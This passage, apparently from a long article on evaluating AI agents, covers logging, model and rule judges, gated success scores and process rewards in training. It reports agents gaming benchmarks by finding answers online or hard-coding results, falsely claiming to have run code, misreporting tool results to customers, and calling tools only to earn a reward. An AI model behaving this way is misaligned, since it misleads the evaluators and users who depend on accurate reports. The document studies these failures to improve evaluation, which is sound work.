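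They then trained two copies of one model from the same starting point. The first was rewarded only for correct answers. The second also received a bonus for looks that passed both tests and a small penalty for all other looks. The first copy scored 80.1% on V\*Bench, with 82.1% of its looks spurious. The second scored 89.5%, with 31.4% spurious. The spurious rate was expected to fall because the reward was based on it, so a separate check is more convincing. When the researchers stopped each run at the first look and asked for an answer, the real crop improved the second copy's accuracy by 6.8 points over answering immediately and by 11.0 points over a random patch. For the first copy, the differences were −1.1 and 1.7 points. Models can therefore learn to use their crops, and the weak effects in the other studies are probably due in large part to how those models were trained.

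Calling some of these looks "spurious" is too harsh. When the household robot drives to the kitchen and finds the stove off, its probability for "off" rises only from 95% to 99.7%, so D is less than 0.05. By this measure the trip was barely needed, but the owner asked for exactly that check. A model that already expects the right answer can still have good reason to check. D and E show what changed the model's answer, while an evidence requirement specifies what the model should have seen before answering.

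### What agreement can support

A consistency score is useful for finding contradictions. If an agent writes that a knob is on high but reports that the stove is off, an evaluator can spot the error from the recorded run without access to the model. Evaluators should specify which kind of contradiction the score counts, because a claim that conflicts with the evidence needs a different fix from an action that conflicts with the reasoning.

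Agreement is much weaker evidence, because it can come from an agent that reasons from its observations or from one that settles on an answer first and then writes reasons to fit. DeepEyes could give the right answer after cropping the wrong region, and text that described the crop as helpful would have looked consistent with that answer. To claim that an agent relied on something, an evaluator needs an intervention test, at least on a sample of tasks.

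Developers should be careful about rewarding agreement between reasoning and action during training, because this could teach an agent to write reasoning that matches whatever it was going to do. Liu, Pan and colleagues attribute the ignored crops to a similar problem, in which rewards encouraged models to include crops in their reasoning without checking whether the crops were correct or sufficient.

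## Scoring recorded runs with rules, model judges and people

All process measures except intervention tests are based on recorded runs. An evaluator can score only what the harness logged, and the rules, model judges or people scoring the record will also make some mistakes.

### What the harness has to log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, system prompt, tools and stopping conditions. The execution is the loop of model responses, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading. The grader's input, rubric and decision belong in the log too, because a brittle matching rule or an inconsistent judge can give good behaviour a bad score. In two cases the paper lists, grading faults led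 evaluators to underestimate a model by 16% and 17%.

| Missing from the log | What the evaluator can't score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and access rights | Whether the agent broke a rule or opened a record it wasn't allowed to read |
| Observations as the agent received them | Whether the agent had the evidence |
| Time stamps and step order | Whether the evidence came before the action, and how old it was |
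| Tool arguments | Which customer, file or place the agent asked about |
| Tool results | Whether the call returned the fact |
| Stated reasoning | Whether the reasoning agrees with the evidence and the action |
| Final state | Whether the outcome was correct |
| Grader's input and decision | Whether the agent or the grader caused a failure |

A scorer needs a record of the inputs as the agent received them. If the harness cut a long web page to fit the model's input but logged the whole page, a scorer would credit the agent with text it never saw. A scorer can also overlook information the agent did have. Flynt points out that if a developer writes a fact into the agent's prompt before the run, no tool call records it, so a scorer that reads only tool calls will count the fact as missing.

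Tool results can also reveal faults in the test itself. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentHarm's error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that the agent was being tested. Researchers discovered this only after the test was in use.

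### Three kinds of scorer

| Scorer | What it can check | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Order of steps, records opened, access rights, exact values | High for each new kind of task, then almost nothing per run | Rejecting a valid route that nobody foresaw; repeating a mistake in the rules |
| Model judge | Whether a passage supports a claim, or a screenshot shows a required fact | Several model calls per run, plus a human-labelled sample | Missing visual details; accepting plausible but unsupported text |
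| Human reviewers | Anything in the log, including whether a requirement makes sense | Minutes to hours per run | Overlooking details in long runs; disagreeing about unclear criteria |

Rules work well when the log contains a definite answer. The SafeActBench program's results, for example, almost always matched human reviewers' judgements. Rules work badly when the same behaviour can take many forms. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching logs for the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals that used other words. They replaced the search with a model judge given written definitions of four categories, and report 99.0% accuracy across all four on 400 labelled samples.

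### Rules that check the agent's search

Flynt built GroundEval to score agents entirely by rules. Each task has a contract that specifies what the agent must check, which evidence it may use, what the person it is acting for could access and when, and which fields the answer must contain. The contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps. To draft a contract, an adapter (a small program that connects GroundEval to the agent's software) runs the agent once and records its tool calls and results. A validation program then checks the draft for structural faults, such as an empty list of places to search, and a person corrects it.

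The questions are of three types:

- *Silence* questions, such as the postmortem question described earlier, ask whether something happened.
- *Perspective* questions ask what someone could have known. For example, could Morgan have known on 5 March that the customer Acme might leave? A report dated 12 March can't support a "yes".
- *Counterfactual* questions ask whether one event caused another. The two events must share an identifier, such as a ticket number, so it isn't enough that one came soon after the other.

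Besides answers drawn from later or forbidden records, these contracts catch the use of another user's data, incomplete searches, irrelevant citations, and cases where the agent reverses cause and effect. The score is

score = (w₁ × answer + w₂ × trajectory) × (1 − v)²

where v is the share of tool calls that broke an access or time limit. The weights for answer and trajectory are 0.3 and 0.7 for silence questions, 0.4 and 0.6 for perspective, and 0.5 each for counterfactual. If a quarter of the calls broke a limit, the agent keeps 56% of its score.

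Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events. In one case, the agent had to say whether an internal web page had been created on 2 March. It answered that no such page existed, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the trajectory 0.273. With the trajectory weighted at 0.7, the total was 0.191.

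The judges received only the question and the agent's prose, without a record of its searches or the correct answer, so this isn't a fair comparison of rules and judges. The case does show that a judge shouldn't grade evidence from prose alone. A judge with the full log might have noticed the missing page.

Flynt also ran the model without any tools, as a blind control.

| Questions | Number | Answer score, no tools | Answer score, with tools | Trajectory score, with tools |
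|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Counterfactual | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
| Silence | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |

The model did worse with tools on two of the three question types. On silence questions, it scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps it searched badly and then relied on what it found, as in the case of the missing page. These results don't yet show that agents that find more evidence answer better on this test.

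GroundEval always gives the same log the same score, which makes it useful for comparing versions of an agent. But the score can be no better than the contract. In one counterfactual case, the agent had to decide whether an outside contact would have written a message if colleagues hadn't opened an incident. It said the two were unrelated, because one concerned a data-streaming fault and the other a rule about code ownership. Under the contract, this answer is wrong because the simulated company's event log links them. The agent did ignore a discussion thread that its search had found, but the rules provide no way for a reader who doubts the link to contest the score.

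The published scores also need checking. In one of Flynt's perspective cases, the agent made seven forbidden requests, but its reported score of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, with no penalty for violations. Flynt seems to apply the penalty only to averages.

GroundEval can't score style or the general quality of an answer, and it can't evaluate an agent without an adapter. It misses any requirement that didn't come up in the first run unless the human reviewer adds it.

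### A judge that extracts the evidence first

To score screenshots from live websites, Nam and colleagues use a model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The judge transcribes the text on each screenshot and lists visual details such as badges, colours and the contents of photos. Its instructions forbid it to assess success at this stage or to treat the agent's thoughts as evidence.
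2. **Map.** The judge splits the agent's answer into claims. It then matches each claim, and each evidence requirement, to entries in the extracted list and quotes the relevant words. Claims with no match stay on the list.
3. **Verify.** The judge checks the matches again, using only the entries cited in step 2. For example, a visible title can prove that a course exists but not that it suits beginners. If the judge needs words like "likely" or "suggests" to connect the evidence to the claim, the claim is unsupported.

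To validate the judge, the researchers compared its labels with human labels on 126 runs, spread evenly over the two languages and three task types. Each run received one of four labels: failure, success without the required evidence, success with claims beyond the evidence, or fully grounded success. The judge matched the human label in 115 runs, or 91.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.864:

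kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply about 36% agreement by chance. Two other judge models, from OpenAI and Google, agreed with people in 88.1% and 92.1% of runs.

The extraction step makes a large difference. The researchers kept the judge model and the runs the same and changed only the input.

| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
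|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence extracted as text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

A judge that receives every screenshot at once has to work from shrunken images, and one that receives a few at a time loses the earlier context. Extracting text from one screenshot at a time avoids both problems.

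However, later steps cannot recover a detail missed in step 1. In one run, an agent recommended a table with a round top and slim legs, as shown in the product photo. The extracted text left out these details, so all three judge models wrongly marked the answer as ungrounded. Judges can also add unnecessary requirements. When an agent correctly reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning, the main judge failed it for not opening the city's alerts page, although a human reviewer accepted the search results as evidence.

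Agreement was lowest on visual tasks (85.7%). It was higher on Korean tasks (95.2%) than on English ones (87.3%). Errors at this rate can easily reverse a close ranking, such as the GPT agent's two-task lead over Gemini on the English tasks with unstated conditions.

Model judges may be easier to check if each answers one narrow question. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (2026) describes early work at the US standards institute on "probes", model judges that compare every citation in an agent's research report with a set of trusted documents. One probe tests whether the source supports the claim, another whether the claim leaves out part of the source's message, and a third whether the source is strong enough for the claim. Each verdict goes into a machine-readable audit trail with a written reason, so a user can see which citation failed and why. But a claim can pass all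 three probes even if the agent drew it from its training and found the citation afterwards, so an evaluator still needs the log to see when the agent read the source.

### Judges need a blind control too

A model judge may reach the right verdict without using the evidence, just as an agent may act correctly without using it. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain why agents had failed in 270 runs in simulated homes and on computers. In one run, an agent filling in an expense claim read a grade of B as an A. Much later, it applied the full allowance and entered too large an amount. A correct diagnosis identifies which of six stages the error arose in (here, describing what was on the screen) and which of nine mechanisms caused it (here, misreading a value). Two people labelled each run independently, a model reviewed their labels, and the two people then agreed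 on a reference diagnosis.

The researchers then removed all the images and had GPT-5.6 Sol diagnose the same runs again.

| Runs | Diagnosis | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough for the diagnosis (125) | Stage correct | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| | Mechanism correct | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| Diagnosis needs an image (145) | Stage correct | 53.1% | 48.3% |
| | Mechanism correct | 36.6% | 29.0% |

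In the first group, the model named the right stage in 13 more runs without images, but the right mechanism in six fewer. The text is sufficient in this group, so doing well without images is not a fault. But the model's better stage score evidently didn't come from understanding better what went wrong.

The second group is more worrying because each diagnosis needs at least one fact that appears only in an image, yet the model named the right stage in 70 of 145 runs without images, compared with 77 with them. Some of the 70 may be reasonable inferences from the text. Others are probably guesses, which are more likely to be right because most errors in the collection arise in two stages, reasoning and action. An evaluator who tested this judge only on stages would overestimate how much it relies on the images.

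A convincing explanation can still be wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to trace how an error led to later ones, its explanations scored 84.9 out of 100 for support in the log, but only 15.0 for identifying the right events and 2.9 for connecting them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped to grade that support. The graders could not see which model had written each explanation, but a model may still favour reasoning like its own.

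Before trusting a judge, an evaluator should therefore run it on the question and the agent's answer without the observations. When asked whether the agent saw the required evidence, a good judge will answer "can't tell". The two judges in Flynt's example were in this position and gave high scores anyway. The evaluator can also delete the one screenshot that contains the decisive fact, or replace it with a screenshot from another run, which should change the verdict from supported to unsupported. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge is relying on something else, such as how plausible the answer sounds.

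### What human work buys

People can write down in advance what each step should produce instead of reviewing every run. *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 418 tasks in which an agent has to crop, rotate or enhance an image and often search the web. Annotators recorded each step's purpose and the tool it required. If a step should produce a new image, they added a correct example and a test question, such as what road name the image shows. For web searches, they recorded the keywords, the page addresses and the expected finding.

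With these checkpoints, evaluators can separately score whether the agent used the right tool at the right step and whether the resulting image contained the evidence. An agent that crops the wrong part of a photo passes the first check and fails the second.

The benchmark has over 2,000 checkpoints. Building it took more than 10 person-hours per task, or over 4,180 hours in total, which is about two years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators can reuse the checkpoints for every new agent, but each new task needs the same effort again.

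People can also use a model to find the runs worth reading. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They then searched 1,634 runs from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour described in a rubric. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had written fixed, plausible-looking results into their code to pass the benchmark's tests. In about 40% of failed runs, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

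By inspecting logs, the researchers also found a fault in one of the harnesses. An agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after paying for the full evaluation, and had to discard that agent's results. Reading a few dozen logs from a trial run would cost little and might reveal such faults earlier.

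### Validating a scorer

Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent by reading a sample of the runs it had flagged. Nam and colleagues did the same with 27 runs that their judge had marked as successes without evidence. These checks measure precision, the share of flagged runs that have the fault. They can't measure recall, the share of faulty runs that the scorer flags, because nobody reads the runs it passed.

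Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs as unsupported. Reviewers read 50 of the flagged runs and confirm 45, so precision is 90%. They also read 100 of the 900 runs that the judge passed and find five unsupported ones. Scaling up from these samples gives about 90 unsupported runs among those flagged and 45 among those passed. The judge therefore agrees with people on 94.5% of all runs but misses a third of the unsupported ones.

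The following procedure, based largely on the advice of Dubois and colleagues, avoids this problem:

1. Write definitions for each label, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify.
2. Run the scorer, then draw a sample that covers every label, task type, outcome and range of run lengths. Include runs that the scorer passed, and take extra examples of rare faults.
3. Have people label the sample in random order without seeing the scorer's verdicts. One careful reviewer may be enough for objective facts, but matters of judgement need at least two.
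4. Calculate precision and recall for each label and task type. If the sample contains extra examples of rare faults, weight the results to match the full set of runs.
5. For a model judge, run the blind control and the screenshot test.
6. Read the disagreements, correct the definitions or rules, and measure again on fresh runs.

Step 6 needs new runs because a scorer adjusted to fit one sample will look better on that sample than elsewhere. Dubois and colleagues, for instance, found that their refusal judge failed to catch agents that gave up by calling a task unsolvable. They added this case to the definition and then checked the judge against the same labelled set, so the second check can't show how well the judge handles new cases.

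There is no agreed sample size. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their data and call the question open. As a rough guide, 91.3% agreement on 126 runs is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 85% to 95%.

The purpose of the evaluation determines which errors matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete databases, where the scorer should flag anything suspicious because people can quickly dismiss false alarms. If the aim is to report how often agents act without evidence, both false alarms and misses distort the figure. In both cases, evaluators need to validate the scorer again if they change the judge model, because two models can apply the same rubric differently.

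## Combining process measures with task success

Scoring the runs shows how often the agent was right and how often it had its evidence in time. An evaluator can report these results separately, combine them in a weighted average, or apply a gate, which counts a success only if the run also passes the process checks. This choice can change which of two agents looks better. Anthropic describes similar options for combining any set of graders: a weighted score that must reach a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass, or a mixture of the two.

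### Two agents over 100 runs

In a constructed example, two agents handle the same 100 refund requests. Agent A gets 80 right. It has all the required evidence before acting in 60 runs, and 52 of those are correct. In 10 other runs, it looks up the evidence only after acting. Agent B gets 74 right. It has all the required evidence before acting in 72 runs, and 66 of those are correct.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
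|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Evidence complete before acting | 60% | 72% |
| Supported success | 52% | 66% |
| Accuracy with the evidence | 86.7% (52 of 60) | 91.7% (66 of 72) |
| Accuracy without the evidence | 70.0% (28 of 40) | 28.6% (8 of 28) |

Agent A leads by six points on accuracy, and Agent B leads by 14 points on supported success. A's lead in accuracy comes entirely from runs without the evidence, where it made 28 correct decisions and B made eight. If the mix of requests changed and A's unsupported decisions were then correct only as often as B's, A's accuracy would fall to about 63%.

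A check that ignored the order of events would also count the 10 late lookups. It would credit A with evidence in 70 runs, and A would look almost as careful as B.

Readers can't work out the number of supported successes, meaning correct runs that also had evidence, from accuracy and the evidence rate alone. If an agent has 80 correct runs and 60 runs with evidence out of 100, it could have between 40 and 60 supported successes. The evaluator therefore also has to publish how many runs had both, which lets readers calculate the counts for all four combinations of outcome and evidence.

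### What an average hides

With equal weights, the average of accuracy and the evidence rate is 70 for A and 73 for B. If accuracy gets 80% of the weight, A leads 76.0 to 73.6. The ranking changes when accuracy's weight passes two thirds, and the evaluator has no basis in the refund task for choosing a weight above or below that point. If the evaluator ignores the order of events, A leads 75 to 73 even with equal weights.

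An average over the steps of a single run has a similar weakness. Gritta and colleagues propose a compliance score based on a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the run, such as whether the agent used a search tool or identified the right event. A model judge reads the full trajectory and answers each question. The unweighted score is the share of "yes" answers, and the weighted score penalises an agent more for omitting high-risk steps.

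One of their tasks asks how many points drivers older than 28 scored in a particular Formula 1 race. The agent has to identify the race from something the driver Kimi Räikkönen said at the previous one, then find the results and the drivers' ages. The checklist has 12 questions. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered correctly and missed only the last step, because it added up the points without a code tool. Its unweighted score was 92, but that step had a high weight, so its weighted score was 84. GPT-4.1-mini identified the wrong drivers and gave a wrong answer, yet its weighted score was 97 because the researchers gave reasoning steps less weight than tool use. A third model, o3-mini, scored 25 after it never checked the race calendar, named the wrong race and falsely reported running code.

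The full study covered only 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and five new tasks. The checklists had 99 questions in total for the GAIA set and 34 for the new tasks. The new tasks controlled for GAIA answers that had leaked onto the internet.

| Model | GAIA, weighted compliance | GAIA, accuracy | New tasks, weighted compliance | New tasks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
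| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 53.3% | 79.8 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 33.3% | 79.6 | 60% |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 40.0% | 39.7 | 40% |

On GAIA, o3-mini answered six questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered five, although o3-mini's compliance was 26 points lower. A difference of one question is too small to rank the models by accuracy, but the difference in compliance is large and appears in both sets of tasks. The GPT-4.1 judge agreed with human annotators on 95.6% of the checklist questions for GAIA and 98.1% of those for the other tasks. These models are old now, so the study is mainly useful as a test of the method.

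Gritta and colleagues recommend reading the runs in which accuracy and compliance disagree. A correct answer with low compliance may come from a shortcut, a bad checklist or a valid route nobody had thought of. A compliance score is good for finding such runs, but a high score doesn't prove that an agent did everything essential. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps in a refund scores 90%, even if the step it skipped was checking that the customer was entitled to the money.

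### A gate on customer-service tasks

*Beyond Task Completion*, published in March 2026 by researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, uses a gate to deal with this. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, separates an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user. It compares these actions with the written policy, the tool results and the conversation, and scores the agent on four axes:

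- **Utility:** whether the agent completed the task, according to the benchmark's own rule.
- **Efficiency:** the time, turns, tokens and tool calls it used, and whether any calls were redundant.
- **Interaction quality:** how much it asked of the user and how long its messages were, whether it followed the user's wishes and answered their questions, and whether it had the right account, protected personal data and kept a suitable tone.
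- **Procedural integrity:** whether its actions complied with the policy, its statements about the policy were accurate, its claims about its own actions were true, and the data it reported matched the tool results.

The gate multiplies task success by six checks, each scored 1 or 0:

gated success = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

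The first four checks are the integrity checks in the order above, and the last two cover the user's wishes and questions. If an agent completes the task but fails the gate, the researchers call the result a "corrupt success". The gate excludes efficiency. It also excludes account identity, privacy and tone, on which every model had a perfect score.

The researchers applied the method to the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Three models attempted every task four times. The last two columns of the table show how often a model succeeded in all four attempts at a task.

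| Tasks and model | Success | Gated success | Successes disqualified | All four succeed | All four pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
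| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The gate disqualified 27% to 78% of the reported successes. It also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the retail tasks, much as evidence checks reordered the web agents that Nam and colleagues tested.

In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note that said the customer was a Gold member. The run got full marks because the agent had opened the profile and left the database unchanged. It would also pass a check that the evidence came before the action. It fails only the data check, because the note contradicts the tool result. In another successful run, Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m.

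The disqualification rates don't measure how often agents acted without evidence. Among the error types in the gate, only "missing required check" directly describes a skipped lookup, and many of the others are false statements to the customer. This may be why the rates are so much higher than the 8–17% near-miss rate that Rabinovich and colleagues found among runs that changed an airline database.

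Human reviewers checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had disqualified and agreed with 124 of the disqualifications. This measures the judge's precision but not its recall. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the agents being evaluated, so if it missed faults in reasoning like its own, GPT-5's reported lead is too large.

The review also found faults in the benchmark. In one run, a simulated customer asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking. The benchmark passed the run because the database hadn't changed, and would have failed it if GPT-5 had made the legitimate booking. The judge then marked the missing booking as an inconsistency. That reason for disqualifying the run was wrong, but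 the disqualification still stands because GPT-5 had made a real mistake earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer against their explicit wishes.

### Choosing what belongs in the gate

Each added check makes a gate harder to pass. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's pass rates on the six checks averaged 94%, but only 73% of its successes passed all six. The judge's errors also add up. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good runs on each of six checks, and the errors are independent, the gate rejects 11% of good runs.

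*Beyond Task Completion* concedes that its gate treats every violation as equally serious. An unanswered question about baggage reduces a run's score to 0, as does a refund to the wrong person. The paper suggests weighting violations by risk, but a weighted score would again let good results on some checks offset a serious failure on another. A better compromise is to gate only on the few checks whose failure makes a success unacceptable, and to report the rest separately. For a refund, the gate might require evidence of identity and eligibility before payment, while tone and message length get their own scores.

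The evaluator should publish the success rate without the process checks and the number of runs that each check disqualifies, so that readers who disagree with a check can see how much it affects the results. For example, Ran and colleagues report ROAM-Bench results by task type, so readers can separate the disputed landmark requirement from the others.

### Objections to process scores

An agent may already know the answer to a question, such as who founded Apple, and should not have to search for it. Anthropic found that testing only whether an agent searches when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its engineers therefore built web search tests that included both questions the model should answer from memory and questions that need a search, such as the weather. Process evaluations can do the same by including tasks that require no evidence and counting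 unnecessary lookups on them. For facts that rarely change, such as a company's refund period, whether the agent should have to look them up can reasonably depend on how much harm an outdated answer would cause.

Annotators may also require unnecessary checks. GPT-4.1 lost points for adding up a handful of numbers without a code tool, although it got the right total. Gritta and colleagues don't address whether the step was appropriate, and argue that the agent had to follow it because the protocol made it mandatory. Scoring the step this way is a fair test of whether the agent follows instructions, but not of whether its answer rests on evidence. An evaluator can limit such requirements by asking annotators to state what could go wrong if the agent skipped each one, and by having people attempt the tasks. If careful people often succeed without meeting a requirement, it probably doesn't belong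 in the gate.

Anthropic also warns that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls is brittle, because agents find valid routes that the designers didn't foresee. It advises that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to evaluating coding agents, similarly advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

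This is a good argument against matching a reference route but a weak one against requiring evidence, because dependency checks don't prescribe a route. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund requires the agent to call a tool that verifies the customer's identity, and checks whether the reply is based on the policy the agent retrieved. But no list of valid sources will be complete, so someone has to read a sample of the successes that the gate rejects.

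Looking also takes time and money. GPT-5 followed the policy most often in the τ-bench study, but took 124–147 seconds per task, compared with 26–50 for the other two models. In the stove example, with five lit stoves in 100 homes, the robot that drives to the kitchen finds 4.75 of them on average and raises 4.75 false alarms, while the robot that always says "off" finds none. Each lit stove found therefore takes about 21 trips and one false alarm. That is worth it to prevent a fire, but not to find out whether a cupboard door is open. Evaluators should set requirements according to how serious a mistake would be, and publish the time and number of lookups next to the success rate.

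### Rewarding agents for looking

A process measure can also become a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task many times, and training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly favour looking at the evidence or skipping it, and the agent can end up looking more or less often. *TACO* (2026) describes agents trained on outcomes as calling their tools too often. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found the opposite on questions about spatial relations in photos. Their agent zoomed in on parts of an image in about 20% of runs early in training and about 2% by the end, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%.

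An agent rewarded for gathering evidence may do so only to earn the reward. When Kim and colleagues added a bonus for correct runs that included a zoom, the agent used the zoom in every run, but accuracy reached only 59.9%. Halfway through training, the agent with the bonus was zooming about three times as often as the one without it. Its crops overlapped each other about as much as the other agent's (0.557 against 0.554, where 1 means identical crops) and were about equally relevant to the question. Measuring evidence seeking by the number of zooms would therefore have shown a large improvement even though the crops were no more relevant.

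Their best result, 62.9%, came from encouraging the agent to try more varied behaviour, and that agent zoomed in only 3% of runs by the end. The whole photo was always in view, so many questions may not have needed a closer look. In contrast, an agent that has to open a record to learn a customer's refund status can't get the answer from what is already in view.

Peng and colleagues pay only for looks that pass the two tests described earlier, for whether the look was needed and whether the model used the pixels. Their starting model passed both tests in only 10–12% of its looks. For each run, the reward is

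reward = correct answer (1 or 0) + bonus − 0.05 × number of looks that earned no bonus

A look can earn a bonus only if the run's answer is correct. The bonus grows with the smaller of the two test values, up to a total of 0.7 per run. The agent can look at most six times, so a correct run always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one never scores above 0. The agent therefore can't gain by searching well and then giving a wrong answer.

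The researchers trained copies of the same model with different versions of this reward. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. For V\*Bench, it also gives the number of looks per question and the share of looks that failed at least one test.

| Reward | Accuracy | Looks per question | Looks failing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Full reward | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |
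| No charge for failed looks | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% |
| No bonus for useful looks | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| Only tests whether the look was needed | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Only tests whether the model used the pixels | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |

With the full reward, the agent looked about as often as with the outcome reward, but its looks were much more useful. Removing the penalty led to more looking, and removing the bonus led to less. The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the last column, which uses the same tests as the reward. On V\*Bench, the gain was largest, at 15.8 points, for the third of questions with the smallest targets, where looking should help most.

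This reward would be a poor choice for the household robot, because the robot's trip to the kitchen can fail the first test and be penalized. Training could then teach the robot to skip the check its owner asked for. A reward based on evidence requirements would avoid this. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) uses a fixed list of required evidence for each question. It gives separate credit for aiming a tool call at a required item and for stating the relevant information after the result arrives, and it deducts points for repeated calls and for calls that serve no requirement.

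The other approach compares the agent's search with a person's. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, recorded how people searched the images for 1,104 questions, including their mouse movements, pauses and zooms. A program turned each recording into a short description of where the person looked and what they found. During training, a model judge compares the agent's search with this description and scores it from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including whether the agent obtained enough evidence and whether each step made progress. The reward is

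reward = correct answer (1 or 0) × search score

This method gives credit only for correct answers, and more credit when the search was better. The agent never sees the human description.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.3% across six tests with this reward and 34.0% with a reward for correct answers only. The 10-point gain somewhat overstates the improvement, because initial training in tool use had lowered the model's score to 31.4%, from 40.1% without any tools. The gain over the original model is about four points. Across four models, the new reward beat the reward for correct answers only by 2.5 to 10.3 points.

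The human recordings account for most of the benefit. When the judge scored searches without them, average accuracy was 36.4%. When the researchers paired each question with the recording for a different question, average accuracy fell to 28.6%, which was lower than before reinforcement learning, so a process reward with the wrong requirements can be worse than no process reward.

Chen and colleagues also report that training on outcomes alone made search worse on the hardest test. Accuracy rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the search score of correct runs fell from 71.5 to 65.6. Those percentages match seven and nine correct answers out of 106, so these search scores are averages over very few runs. Over all six tests, the search score hardly changed (82.0 to 82.1). The data therefore support the weaker claim that rewarding correct answers didn't improve the search.

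Training with the search reward first may also make later training with the outcome reward more effective. The researchers trained one copy on 400 questions with the search reward and another with the outcome reward, then trained both on 600 more questions with the outcome reward. The second stage added 6.1 points for the first copy and 0.9 for the other.

Researchers disagree about whether to reward good searches that end in a wrong answer. In *FaithEyes* (2026), rewarding tool use only in correct runs caused tool calls to fall almost to zero. *FaithEyes* attributes this to the agent getting no credit for good tool use on questions it can't yet answer. Kim and colleagues also gave their bonus only in correct runs, but their agent zoomed every time. This may be because their bonus required only one zoom, while *FaithEyes* scores the share of calls that were helpful. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026)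 doesn't reward tool calls and only deducts points for unnecessary ones. This gives the agent no reason to add calls for show, but also no extra reason to make necessary ones.

A developer needs to test a trained agent with a different measure from the one used to reward it. An agent trained on supported success can learn to open the required page and then give the answer it would have given anyway. An intervention test can detect this. The developer should also keep some evidence requirements out of training and use a different judge for the final evaluation.

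### Rules for reporting

Reports should state the denominator of each percentage and give the counts, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need. Agent A made 28 correct decisions without the evidence, which is 28% of its runs, 35% of its correct runs and 70% of its runs without evidence. Readers need the second figure to judge how far to trust a success, and the third to judge how well the agent guesses. For Agent B, the same three figures are 8%, 11% and 29%.

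Readers need published blind controls to interpret A's 70% accuracy in the runs where it acted without evidence. If a model given no observations also gets 70% of the refund requests right, A did no better in those runs than a model can do on this test without evidence. If the blind model gets only 30% right, either A had easier cases in those runs or it found a cue that the evaluator doesn't know about.

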